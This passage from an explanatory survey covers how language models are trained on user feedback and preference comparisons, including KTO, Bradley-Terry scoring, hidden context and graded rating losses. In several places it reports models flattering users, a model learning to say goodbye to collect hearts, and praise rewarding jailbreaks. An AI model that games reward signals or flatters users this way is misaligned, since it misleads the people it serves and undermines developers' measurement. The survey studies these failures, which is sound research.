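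The team did use two of the signals, thumbs-ups and continued chatting, in a smaller role. These signals help rank candidate answers in rejection sampling, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and then learns to imitate the best one. A bias can still affect which answer is chosen, but only among answers that the candidate models already write.

### Training directly on thumbs with KTO

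KTO drops the separate predictor and pushes each marked answer directly above or below a baseline, z₀. The baseline is, in theory, the model's average drift from its starting point, which *KTO* estimates by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. If the model makes answers of all kinds more likely, the baseline rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good ones.

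The method assumes that each mark shows whether an answer is desirable in itself. It also needs a mark for every example, so developers must either drop the unrated majority or count it as bad. *KTO* recommends giving the good examples a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If 999 unrated answers were counted as bad for every heart, each heart would need about 1,000 to 1,500 times the weight of an unrated answer.

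*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression that lets good and bad marks count differently and plays down confident examples. In a language model, the loss plays down extreme examples in both directions. The size of the push is proportional to

σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), where z = β(s − z₀)

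KTO's factor is 0.25 when an answer is at the baseline and 0.007 when z is −5. DPO does the opposite, with a factor of 0.993 at a margin of −5. In KTO, a thumbs-up therefore has little effect if the model is now very unlikely to give that answer. This limits the damage from mistaken ratings, but it also means the model learns little from answers that are unusual but good. It gives little protection when many raters like flattery, because models can easily produce flattering answers.

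In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried KTO on feedback that people had typed into real chats, such as "Great job!" or a complaint about a missing label. They used GPT-4o-mini to find these comments in two collections of chat logs, LMSYS (from Chatbot Arena) and WildChat (from a free chatbot service). In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules and encourages it when it does. In WildChat, praise tended to follow well-written, demanding prompts. Depending on the dataset, the same praise can therefore reward either a good answer or a harmful one.

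The table shows what KTO did to two 7-billion-parameter models on WildBench, a benchmark of hard questions from real users.

| Model | Before KTO | Trained on LMSYS feedback | Trained on WildChat feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

Mistral, which started far behind, gained a lot from the WildChat feedback, while Vicuna got worse with both sets of feedback. Labelling errors may be part of the problem. When Liu, Zhang and Choi checked GPT-4o-mini against hand-labelled conversations, it correctly sorted only 55% of the messages into praise, criticism or neither.

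### Thanks for a job that failed

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how well small models could learn on the job from users' reactions. Each night, a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters trained on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In most experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store for simulated customers, who knew whether it had bought the right thing. When the true outcome determined which attempts were accepted, the model's exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

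Kongsilp then replaced that judge with a second small model that read only the customers' reactions. An early version counted politeness as success. For example, it gave the top score to "thank you so much for trying to help me!", written by a shopper whose assistant had bought nothing. Three of the five runs were trained on such thanks on the first night and fell to 3 points or lower.

The next version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It treated silence, vague replies and thanks for trying as no information, rather than as a yes or a no. It counted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8% in the earlier version. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model got only about two lessons a day. By day 60 those four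 runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp couldn't establish.

In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on the judge's verdicts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, and with three runs of each, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The failures the judge had accepted may therefore explain only part of the fall.

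Real users may be more or less polite than simulated ones, but they can't report what they don't know either. A patient may sincerely thank a chatbot for dangerous medical advice, and the danger can't be inferred from the thanks, whatever loss function is used in training.

### User signals as one check among several

Han and colleagues reply that trained annotators have their own bias, since they follow guidelines that researchers wrote and their priorities may differ from those of users. Hearts come from users, and the correlation of 0.95 suggests that a model can predict them well. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

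The lack of pairs isn't a serious technical obstacle either. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's "helpful" preference pairs, randomly kept one answer from each and trained a classifier on the resulting good and bad labels. It was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from comparisons, as in the early tests of KTO, rather than from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

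They propose using the heart score to screen new versions before release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. This is much safer than training on the score, because a model can't learn to say goodbye for hearts if hearts aren't part of its reward. They suggest that developers who do want to train on hearts count them only when the helpfulness model also rates the answer highly. Even a small weight of 0.1 on the heart score nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye", although it didn't produce the repeated farewells.

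Using several checks protects a developer only if at least one of them can fail a model that users like. Adding another automatic score may not be enough, since rubric scores can also rise while answers get worse. In April 2025 OpenAI's automated tests and its user trial both missed the sycophancy, and the only warning came from a few uneasy testers. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and hold a model back over its behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

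## Do Bradley-Terry scores show how much better an answer is?

Defenders of binary verdicts infer strength of preference from how much judges disagree. This works only if people choose roughly as Bradley-Terry assumes, and Whitfill and Slocum's check against stated prices didn't settle whether the resulting scores correctly measure how much better one answer is than another. Their accuracy depends largely on how far real judges depart from the assumptions and how each departure changes the scores.

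### What happens when the assumptions fail

Bradley-Terry assumes that all judges share one scale and that their errors have the same shape and spread for every answer. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, that an answer's score doesn't depend on which answer it is compared with, and that nobody finds two answers equally good.

Suppose half the judges are experts for whom answer A is 4 points better than answer B, and the other half can't tell the two apart. The experts choose A 98% of the time and the others 50%, so A wins 74% of comparisons. The fitted gap is then 1.05, which is about half the average gap of 2 and describes neither group. *PEBS* (2026) similarly reports that when raters use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways, a reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who doesn't exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that separating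 the groups afterwards requires rankings of at least three answers, so pairs alone aren't enough.

Differences in taste also distort the gap, just as unequal errors did when the typo was easier to spot than the dangerous advice. Suppose two explanations differ in value by 1, and readers' opinions of each have a standard deviation of 1 around its value. Two poems differ by 3, and opinions of each have a standard deviation of 3. If the opinions follow bell curves, 76% of readers choose the better text in both cases, and Bradley-Terry gives both pairs a gap of 1.15. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

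A reward model could predict both a score and a spread for each answer, but Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons don't determine both, because multiplying every score and every spread by the same number leaves all the choice rates unchanged. Since each comparison stays within one prompt, that number could even differ from prompt to prompt. No change to the loss would supply the missing unit, so they collect two more coarse labels per answer, which state whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are 1 point apart, and 84% of readers place an answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one, the spread is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the spread is 2. In their experiments on four datasets with frequent disagreement, the extra labels improved the reward models, although those labels came from other reward models and language models.

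No set of scores can fit preferences that form a cycle. In choice rates constructed for *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), 98% of people choose answer b over d and 94% choose d over c, yet 64% choose c over b. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank b first and c last, even though most people choose c over b.

An answer's score also depends on which answers it is compared with. A three-paragraph answer may seem thorough next to a one-line reply but thin next to an essay. Its single score averages over the comparisons in the dataset, so it can change if the dataset contains different rivals.

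*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that the formula doesn't account for ties, so developers must decide what to do with them. Suppose 90% of people see no difference between two answers, 9% prefer A and 1% prefer B. Discarding the ties leaves A preferred nine to one, which gives a score gap of 2.2. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side leaves A preferred 54% to 46%, which gives a gap of 0.16. The same judgments can therefore produce gaps that differ by a factor of about 14.

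### Why popular answers get high scores

Differences between judges can also reverse the order of the scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It might be the judge's income, the day of the week or the instructions the judge received. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers.

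The reason lies in the gradient. Fitting stops when the gradient is zero, which happens when, for every answer A,

sum over rivals B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over rivals B of the share who choose A over B

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. For the two sides to be equal, an answer with more wins needs a higher score. The equation doesn't include how much anyone gained from the better answer.

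*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same ranking. IPO, the method with a fixed target gap, also follows it, because its objective is the average chance of winning.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Answer B mentions Pell Grants, government aid for students from low-income families, and answer A leaves them out. Suppose 60% of users don't need the grant and find A better by 1 point, while the 40% who do need it find B better by 10 points. On average, B is ahead by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and its Bradley-Terry score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. That score gap would be the same whether the 40% preferred B by 1 point or by 1,000.

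Defenders of binary verdicts would object that people with a slight preference sometimes choose the answer they like less, while people with a strong preference hardly ever do. The last column of the table therefore shows the results when each person makes errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| A's lead among the 60% | B's lead among the 40% | A's average lead | Fitted gap, no errors | Fitted gap, with errors |
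|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 10 | −3.4 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 10 | −2.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The errors do help in the second row, where they put B ahead. But the gap is much too small, and raising the majority's preference from 1 to 3 puts A ahead again, although B is still better on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, even when judges make errors of this kind.

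Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the scores put answers in the right order if the differences between judges have the same distribution for every answer and are independent from answer to answer. Otherwise, the order can be wrong even if a majority chooses the more valuable answer in every pair. Suppose a is the most valuable of three answers on average, followed by b and then c, and that 51% of judges choose a over b, 60% choose a over c and 99% choose b over c. Then b gets the highest score because so many judges choose it over c. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss so that the scores follow majority preferences. That would fix the order of these three answers but not the college case, in which the majority prefers A.

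Average value is a debatable goal because it assumes that one person's 10 points are worth the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count at least gives everyone the same weight, but it gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, and it depends on which answers the developer happened to compare.

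Shirali and colleagues illustrate this dependence with two equally large groups of users who disagree about two answers, whose average values are 4.5 and 5. DPO ranks the more valuable answer higher when a third answer makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, but ranks it lower when the third makes up 4%, even with unlimited data. In another of their examples, one group loves long summaries, a second loves short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. However, people choose them over either alternative only 50.3% of the time, a score gap of about 0.01. Best-of-N sampling would still pick them, whereas reinforcement learning with a normal penalty for drift would barely shift toward them.

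Hidden context also causes errors in models trained on real data. Anthropic's published preferences combine two sets of comparisons, one in which raters chose the more helpful answer and one in which they chose the less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness set. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers, so a developer can't simply drop the helpfulness set. They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. This method ranked the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained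 on both sets.

### A robot push with known odds

Nobody knows the true value of a chatbot's answer, so it is hard to measure how far scores depart from it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying probabilities that can be calculated exactly.

A language world model takes a description of a situation and an action, and gives the probability of each possible outcome. In this study, a simulated robot arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a goal, past an object that it must not touch. The 12 possible outcomes combine where the cube ends up (on the target, elsewhere on the table or off it), whether anything touches the object, and whether the cube drops. The outcome depends on friction, control delay and a small error in one stated distance, none of which the model is given.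 Four levels of friction, four delays and five errors make 80 cases. The researchers simulated all 80 for each layout and type of push, so if 16 of them end in a collision, the true chance of a collision is 20%.

The researchers first trained the model, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, on the true probabilities. On new layouts, its estimate of the chance of a hazard (a contact or a drop) was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then continued its training with comparisons. For each comparison, they drew an outcome according to the true probabilities, and a fixed rule in the software, acting as judge, always chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it.

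They compared three ways to learn from this feedback:

- Bradley-Terry training uses the logarithm of the model's probability as the score, so the chance that outcome i beats outcome j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).
- The judge-aware likelihood uses the same comparisons. For every outcome that might have occurred, it works out what the judge would have decided, then adds up the model's probabilities for the outcomes that lead to the recorded verdict. The loss is minus the logarithm of that sum.
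- Outcome training skips the judge and uses the outcome that actually occurred.

They also ran a control in which the outcomes came from the model's own predictions, so there was nothing new to learn. The table shows the results with 64 comparisons or 64 outcomes per condition (a layout with one type of push). Where a cell has two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Training | Probability given to outcomes that never occur | Acceptable pushes rejected | Utility per decision |
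|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.8% | 1.7% | 13.2 |
| Bradley-Terry | 39.0%, 43.1% | 12.8%, 13.2% | 10.3, 10.3 |
| Judge-aware likelihood | 0.5%, 0.6% | 1.7%, 1.5% | 13.4, 13.4 |
| Actual outcomes | 0.4% | 2.0% | 13.5 |
| Control | 1.1% | 5.9% | 12.0 |

Bradley-Terry training moved about two fifths of the model's probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 cases produced. The misplaced share ranged from 33 to 43 percentage points and didn't shrink as feedback increased from 16 to 1,024 comparisons per condition. With the other methods and the control, it never exceeded 1.4 points. Before training, Shi and colleagues had calculated the probabilities that minimise the expected Bradley-Terry loss, and these put 37.9% on outcomes that never occur, so the error came from the loss itself and not from a failure to minimise it.

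Four of the 12 outcomes make no physical sense, since the cube drops below the table top and yet ends up on the table. When the researchers removed these four and retrained, Bradley-Terry still misplaced 29 points more than the judge-aware likelihood. An outcome missing from 80 cases might also just be rare, but simulating 252 cases per condition reduced the misplaced share only to 34 and 37%. The effect also appeared on conditions the model hadn't trained on, and under five different ways of choosing the candidates.

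### How an outcome that never happens gets one third

A smaller example shows the cause. Suppose a cube slides 10 cm to the left half the time and 10 cm to the right the other half, and a truthful judge compares the candidates "left" and "middle". "Left" wins when the cube goes left, and "middle" wins when it goes right, because the middle is closer to the right than the left is. So each wins half of these comparisons. "Middle" and "right" also beat each other half the time, as do "left" and "right".

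In every pair, each outcome wins half the time, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. The score is the logarithm of a probability, so each outcome gets a probability of one third. The scores therefore give an outcome that never happens the same probability as the two that do, even though the judge was right every time. This holds however many comparisons are made.

The judge-aware likelihood uses the same verdicts. Under the judge's rule, "left" beats "middle" only when the cube goes left, so a win rate of one half means the cube goes left half the time. "Right" also beats "middle" half the time, and only when the cube goes right, so the cube goes right the other half of the time and the probability of the middle is zero.

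Here too, the scores reflect how often something wins. Shi and colleagues treat the actual outcome as the hidden context in the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues. That theorem guarantees only that the scores have the same order as the Borda count, and it assumes that all pairs are equally common. In the robot study, most candidates came from the model's own predictions, and even the order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

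### What the distortion costs

The distorted model's top prediction was still the most likely outcome roughly 94% of the time, compared with 95% before. A developer who checked only the top prediction would hardly notice a change.

The Bradley-Terry model's errors led to worse decisions about when the robot should push. Shi and colleagues let it push only if the predicted chance of a hazard was at most 23%, a threshold they had chosen for the starting model. They defined utility as the chance of success minus three times the chance of a hazard, in percentage points, and counted not pushing as zero. In one condition the true chance of a hazard was 20%, so the robot should have pushed, but the Bradley-Terry model predicted 36.7%. Errors like this lowered utility by 3.2 points per decision compared with the judge-aware likelihood, and by 1.3 to 1.8 points on new conditions.

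The size of this loss depends on the setup. Choosing a new threshold for the distorted model, between 42 and 46%, brought its utility to within a point of the judge-aware version's, because training had mostly preserved the ranking of pushes by risk. But finding that threshold requires the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. Without the four impossible outcomes, which all count as hazards, the average loss fell to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero across six runs. When the penalty for a hazard was nine times the reward for a success, the distorted model did 5 to 6 points better than the judge-aware one, because it overestimated the risk of hazards and so avoided pushes that could incur the large penalty, but this advantage disappeared with more feedback.

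The distortion also affected choices that involved no threshold. When the model had to pick the best of several pushes or decline them all, it lost about 5 points more with Bradley-Terry training than with the judge-aware likelihood. Without the impossible outcomes, the difference was 1.6 points.

The study covers one model, one judge and one simulated task. It shows that scores trained on perfectly truthful verdicts can fit them as well as the formula allows and still be badly wrong as measures of amount. It doesn't show that ordinary preference training ruins chatbots, because its Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to DPO with β = 1 and a starting model that rates all outcomes equally, which isn't how developers train chatbots. A chatbot is also supposed to favour answers that win comparisons, whereas a world model is supposed to estimate how often things happen.

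### Is the label or the loss at fault?

In the robot study, the error came from the loss. The judge-aware likelihood recovered the right probabilities from the same comparisons, so those comparisons must have contained enough information. This supports the researchers who want to keep coarse labels and change the loss.

In the college case, by contrast, knowing exactly how people choose doesn't help. Suppose the developer knows that everyone picks the answer they value more. A judge-aware likelihood built on that rule predicts that 60% will choose A whether the other 40% care a little or a lot, because strength of preference doesn't affect anyone's verdict. Here Whitfill and Slocum are right to blame the label. A better loss function can recover a quantity only if different values of it would have led to different verdicts.

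Even where a judge-aware likelihood would work, developers can seldom write one down. Shi and colleagues could because they had programmed the judge. Nobody has a formula for how a human annotator chooses between two wedding toasts, or for how a different annotator would choose. Bradley-Terry is a guess at such a formula, and it would be the judge-aware likelihood if people chose by a shared value plus random errors with the distribution it assumes. Shi and colleagues describe their judge-aware likelihood as a diagnostic tool, not a practical remedy, and they didn't test a version that had to estimate the judge's rule from data.

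### Do the predicted probabilities match real choices?

Even if a score gap can't be trusted to show how much better an answer is, it might still predict how people choose. Findings about how well calibrated these predictions are vary a good deal with what researchers count as correct.

*RewardUQ* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers with one labeled as better. For two sizes of Qwen model, the expected calibration error was below 0.1 with every method tested, though the smaller model was slightly overconfident in its high-confidence predictions. But the researchers chose training settings partly for good calibration, with an error limit of 0.05 on separate validation data, so ordinary reward models may be less well calibrated.

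*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much higher error on RewardBench, 26.7%, for a baseline model with 32 billion parameters. The two versions trained to predict ordered grades had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. This test sorted answers into bad, normal and good, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in a calculation can make the whole answer wrong, which makes a model's confidence less informative.

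All three tests compare a model's confidence with a benchmark's labels, not with the share of people who prefer each answer. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every pair in a group, and the benchmark records the majority's choice as correct. A reward model that gives the majority's choice 60% in each pair predicts the split exactly. But because it also picks the answer labeled correct every time, the test counts it as underconfident by 40 points.

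Reward models look less reliable in datasets where several people judged each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two such datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, with three to five judgments per pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside pairs where every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. Most of these disagreements were matters of taste or came from ambiguous requests. For example, one person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

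Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset and measured the probability the models assigned to the answer they scored higher. On the first dataset, a model trained on majority votes assigned that answer an average probability of 79% when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and 66% when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual judgment lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. With either training method, the model was about as confident on pairs that divided the annotators as on those where they agreed. Keeping the dissenting votes therefore lowered the model's confidence on all kinds of pairs, but didn't help it distinguish the controversial ones.

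### One judgment per pair

Most preference datasets have no dissenting votes to keep, because only one person judged each pair. If a share p of people would choose A, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the share who choose A among m randomly chosen annotators as p(1 − p)/m. With p = 0.7, a single verdict gives a share of 0 or 1, so it misses the true share by at least 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.46 for one annotator, 0.23 for four and 0.05 for about 84.

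Researchers can still measure average calibration from single verdicts by grouping pairs with similar predictions. Suppose a reward model gives its favored answer a 70% chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, and that answer wins in 70 of them. The model is well calibrated on average. But we would also expect 70 wins if people unanimously chose the favored answer in 40 pairs and were evenly split on the other 60, in which case the 70% prediction would be wrong for every pair.

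*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. Several reward models are trained together, and the share of them that prefers answer A should match the share of people who do, with a small squared error on average across pairs. Even checking this takes many annotators. If 70% of people prefer A, a perfect set of reward models would appear to have a squared error of 0.21 on average when compared with one person's verdict, and 0.04 when compared with the average of five.

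They also point out that infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same vote shares. In the college case, a set of ten reward models, six preferring A and four preferring B, could match the data exactly. The set would match equally well even if the students those four represent were only mildly interested in the grant.

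## Do finer rating scales train better models?

Developers with the budget for only one judgment per pair can still ask annotators how much better one response is than the other, and many do. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, for example, chose among seven grades, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Developers then usually keep only the direction of the preference, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use grades.

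Discarding the grade is easy to defend, because an annotator who marks an answer "slightly better" has said only that the difference is smaller than "better" and larger than nothing. A loss that keeps the grade requires an assumption about how large the difference is, and the losses in use rely on quite different assumptions.

### One "slightly better" in four losses

Suppose an annotator compares two explanations of how vaccines work, A and B, and marks A "slightly better." Afsharrad and colleagues compare several ways to train a model on such a grade. Three come from earlier projects, and the rest are their own. In each formula below, m is the margin of A over B.

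Llama 2's required margin, k, goes into the ordinary loss:

loss = −log σ(m − k)

Here k is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better". The HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the ordinary loss by a weight, w, of 1, 2 or 3, with 1 for the weakest preference:

loss = −w log σ(m)

Apple's engineers turned the grade into a soft label, p:

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four grades, which makes "slightly better" 0.75.

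People choose all these numbers by hand. To avoid that, Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that an annotator perceives the margin with a random logistic error, as in Bradley-Terry, and reports whichever grade covers the perceived value. The boundaries between grades are thresholds, which training adjusts along with the scores. If the thresholds on A's side have reached 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, "slightly better" covers the stretch from 0.5 to 1.5, and

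P(slightly better) = σ(1.5 − m) − σ(0.5 − m)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The table shows the gradient of each loss for the vaccine pair at three margins. Training widens the margin when the gradient is negative and narrows it when the gradient is positive.

| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 | none |
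| Required margin, k = 1 | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.12 | none |
| Scaled, w = 1 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 | none |
| Soft label, p = 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.20 | 1.10 |
| Thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 | −0.44 | 0 | +0.74 | 1.00 |

Only the soft label and the thresholds give this pair a finite best margin. With a weight of 1, the HelpSteer2 loss is the same as Bradley-Terry, so the grade doesn't affect this pair. A "significantly better" pair gets three times the gradient but still has no finite best margin.

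For a pair on its own, weights and required margins change only the speed of learning, but differences in speed leave a lasting gap between pairs. If every margin could grow freely in small steps, a pair with weight 3 would end up with a margin about log 3, or 1.1, larger than a pair with weight 1. Required margins of 3 and 1 would leave a gap of 2, because at large margins a requirement of k has the same effect as a weight of e^k. Llama 2's required margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are therefore equivalent, late in training, to weights of about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.

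### When graded judgments conflict

The choice of loss matters more when judgments conflict. Suppose a network can't distinguish between 100 pairs, so it gives them all the same margin. Annotators marked A "slightly better" in 60 of them and B "significantly better" in the other 40.

| Loss | Best shared margin | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | A |
| Required margins of 1 and 3 | 0.40 | A |
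| Scaled, weights of 1 and 3 | −0.69 | B |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.12 | B |
| Thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | −0.43 | B |

The loss determines whether the same 100 judgments rank A or B first. Required margins barely change the plain loss's result because each pair's gradient is at most 1 in size, whatever its grade, so 40 strong judgments can't outweigh 60 weak ones by much. Weighting has no such limit and counts one "significantly better" as three votes, which is right if annotators mean roughly that. If they pick grades haphazardly, weighting only adds noise, and Xu and colleagues' theorem on binary labels applies.

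### What the thresholds still assume

Even with learned thresholds, the top grade has no best margin. It has no upper boundary, so its loss is −log σ(m − 2.5), which is Llama 2's loss with a learned requirement in place of a chosen one. Both losses keep falling as the margin m grows.

Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if the model sorts every training pair into the right grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. They therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds. The penalty covers only the thresholds, so a top-grade pair's margin could in principle still grow, but in their training runs the scores settled at around 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −2 to −4 for rejected ones. Without the penalty, both scores and thresholds kept growing.

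More fundamentally, the model can't represent a difference that is small but obvious. If two texts differ only by a typo, nearly everyone would prefer the one without it but call it only slightly better. If that pair has a margin of 1, the thresholds in the example imply that 18% of annotators would prefer the text with the typo and another 20% would see no difference. A soft label of 0.75 implies that a quarter would prefer the text with the typo. In both cases the formula treats a weak preference as a disputed one, because it uses a single number for both strength and agreement.

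### How the losses compare on benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and misleading style. The table shows the average result for each loss across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Both | Best in |
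|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required margins | 62.8% | 75.4% | 69.1% | 1 of 12 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 69.4% | 2 of 12 |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 66.8% | 1 of 12 |
| Learned thresholds, same for A and B | 63.8% | 78.5% | 71.1% | 7 of 12 |
| Learned thresholds, separate for A and B | 60.1% | 75.1% | 67.6% | 0 of 12 |
| All-threshold loss | 60.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% | 1 of 12 |

The all-threshold loss, another of their proposals, adds a separate penalty for each threshold that the margin is on the wrong side of.

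Learned thresholds that were the same on both sides did best, but the two other versions with learned thresholds did worse on average than the hand-picked weights. Symmetry makes sense because the order of the answers is arbitrary, so separate thresholds for A and B can capture little besides noise and any tendency to favour the first answer.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the winner's average lead over the scaled loss is under two points. An experiment on corrupted labels gives an idea of how much such scores vary by chance. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly shifted some of the HelpSteer2 grades one step up or down and retrained a Llama model. Its RewardBench average was 84.3% with no grades shifted, 80.8% with three quarters shifted and 84.6% with all shifted. The average didn't fall steadily as more grades were corrupted, so a difference of a few points in any one setting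 may mean very little.

The same experiment suggests that exact grades matter little for picking the better answer. A one-step shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can't reverse a preference, and the benchmarks test only which answer scores higher. A coin toss decided the direction of each shift, so the test doesn't cover annotators who consistently overstate or consistently understate their preferences, although Afsharrad and colleagues present the shifts as a model of such annotators. Replacing grades with completely random ones, which can reverse a preference, did more damage. The average fell to 75.7% when half the grades were replaced.

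The tables leave out plain Bradley-Terry, which discards the grades. In a separate comparison on RewardBench, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and 282 with symmetric thresholds. This is the study's most direct evidence that keeping the grades helps, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model preferred the wrong answer, it did so by 3.83 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the threshold model. However, the two models' scores aren't in the same unit. The penalty on thresholds keeps all of the threshold model's scores small, including its margins when it prefers the right answer, so some of this reduction would appear even if the model were no less confident in its mistakes.

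### Predicting the grade itself

Predicting the annotator's grade for a new pair is a better test of whether the model has learned preference strength. On validation data from HelpSteer3, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

Random guessing among seven grades would come within one grade 29 to 43% of the time, depending on how common the extreme grades are. The model has therefore learned something about strength. But "within one grade" is a lenient standard, because a prediction of "about the same" counts as a success for every pair in which an annotator marked either item slightly better.

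Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the other reward models after training. None of these models came within one grade on even half of the held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, and they conclude that a model has to learn the thresholds during training. The thresholds may instead have done poorly because they were fitted to the training pairs. The model with required margins came within one grade on 77.8% of those pairs but on only 48.7% of new ones. Reward models often give wider margins to pairs they have trained on, and thresholds that suit those margins would be too far apart for new pairs. Fitting the thresholds to separate data might close some of the gap.

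### Five grades, three or two

Those results compare losses on one scale. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares scales by training models on three versions of the same human ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers from a chatbot without safety training, most of them to prompts about gender. They rated each answer for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

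Ali and colleagues then merged the toxicity ratings into three grades (disagree, neutral, agree), and into two grades by dropping the neutral ratings. They used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. In a check of 50 answers, its scores agreed with two human experts' judgments about 85% of the time.

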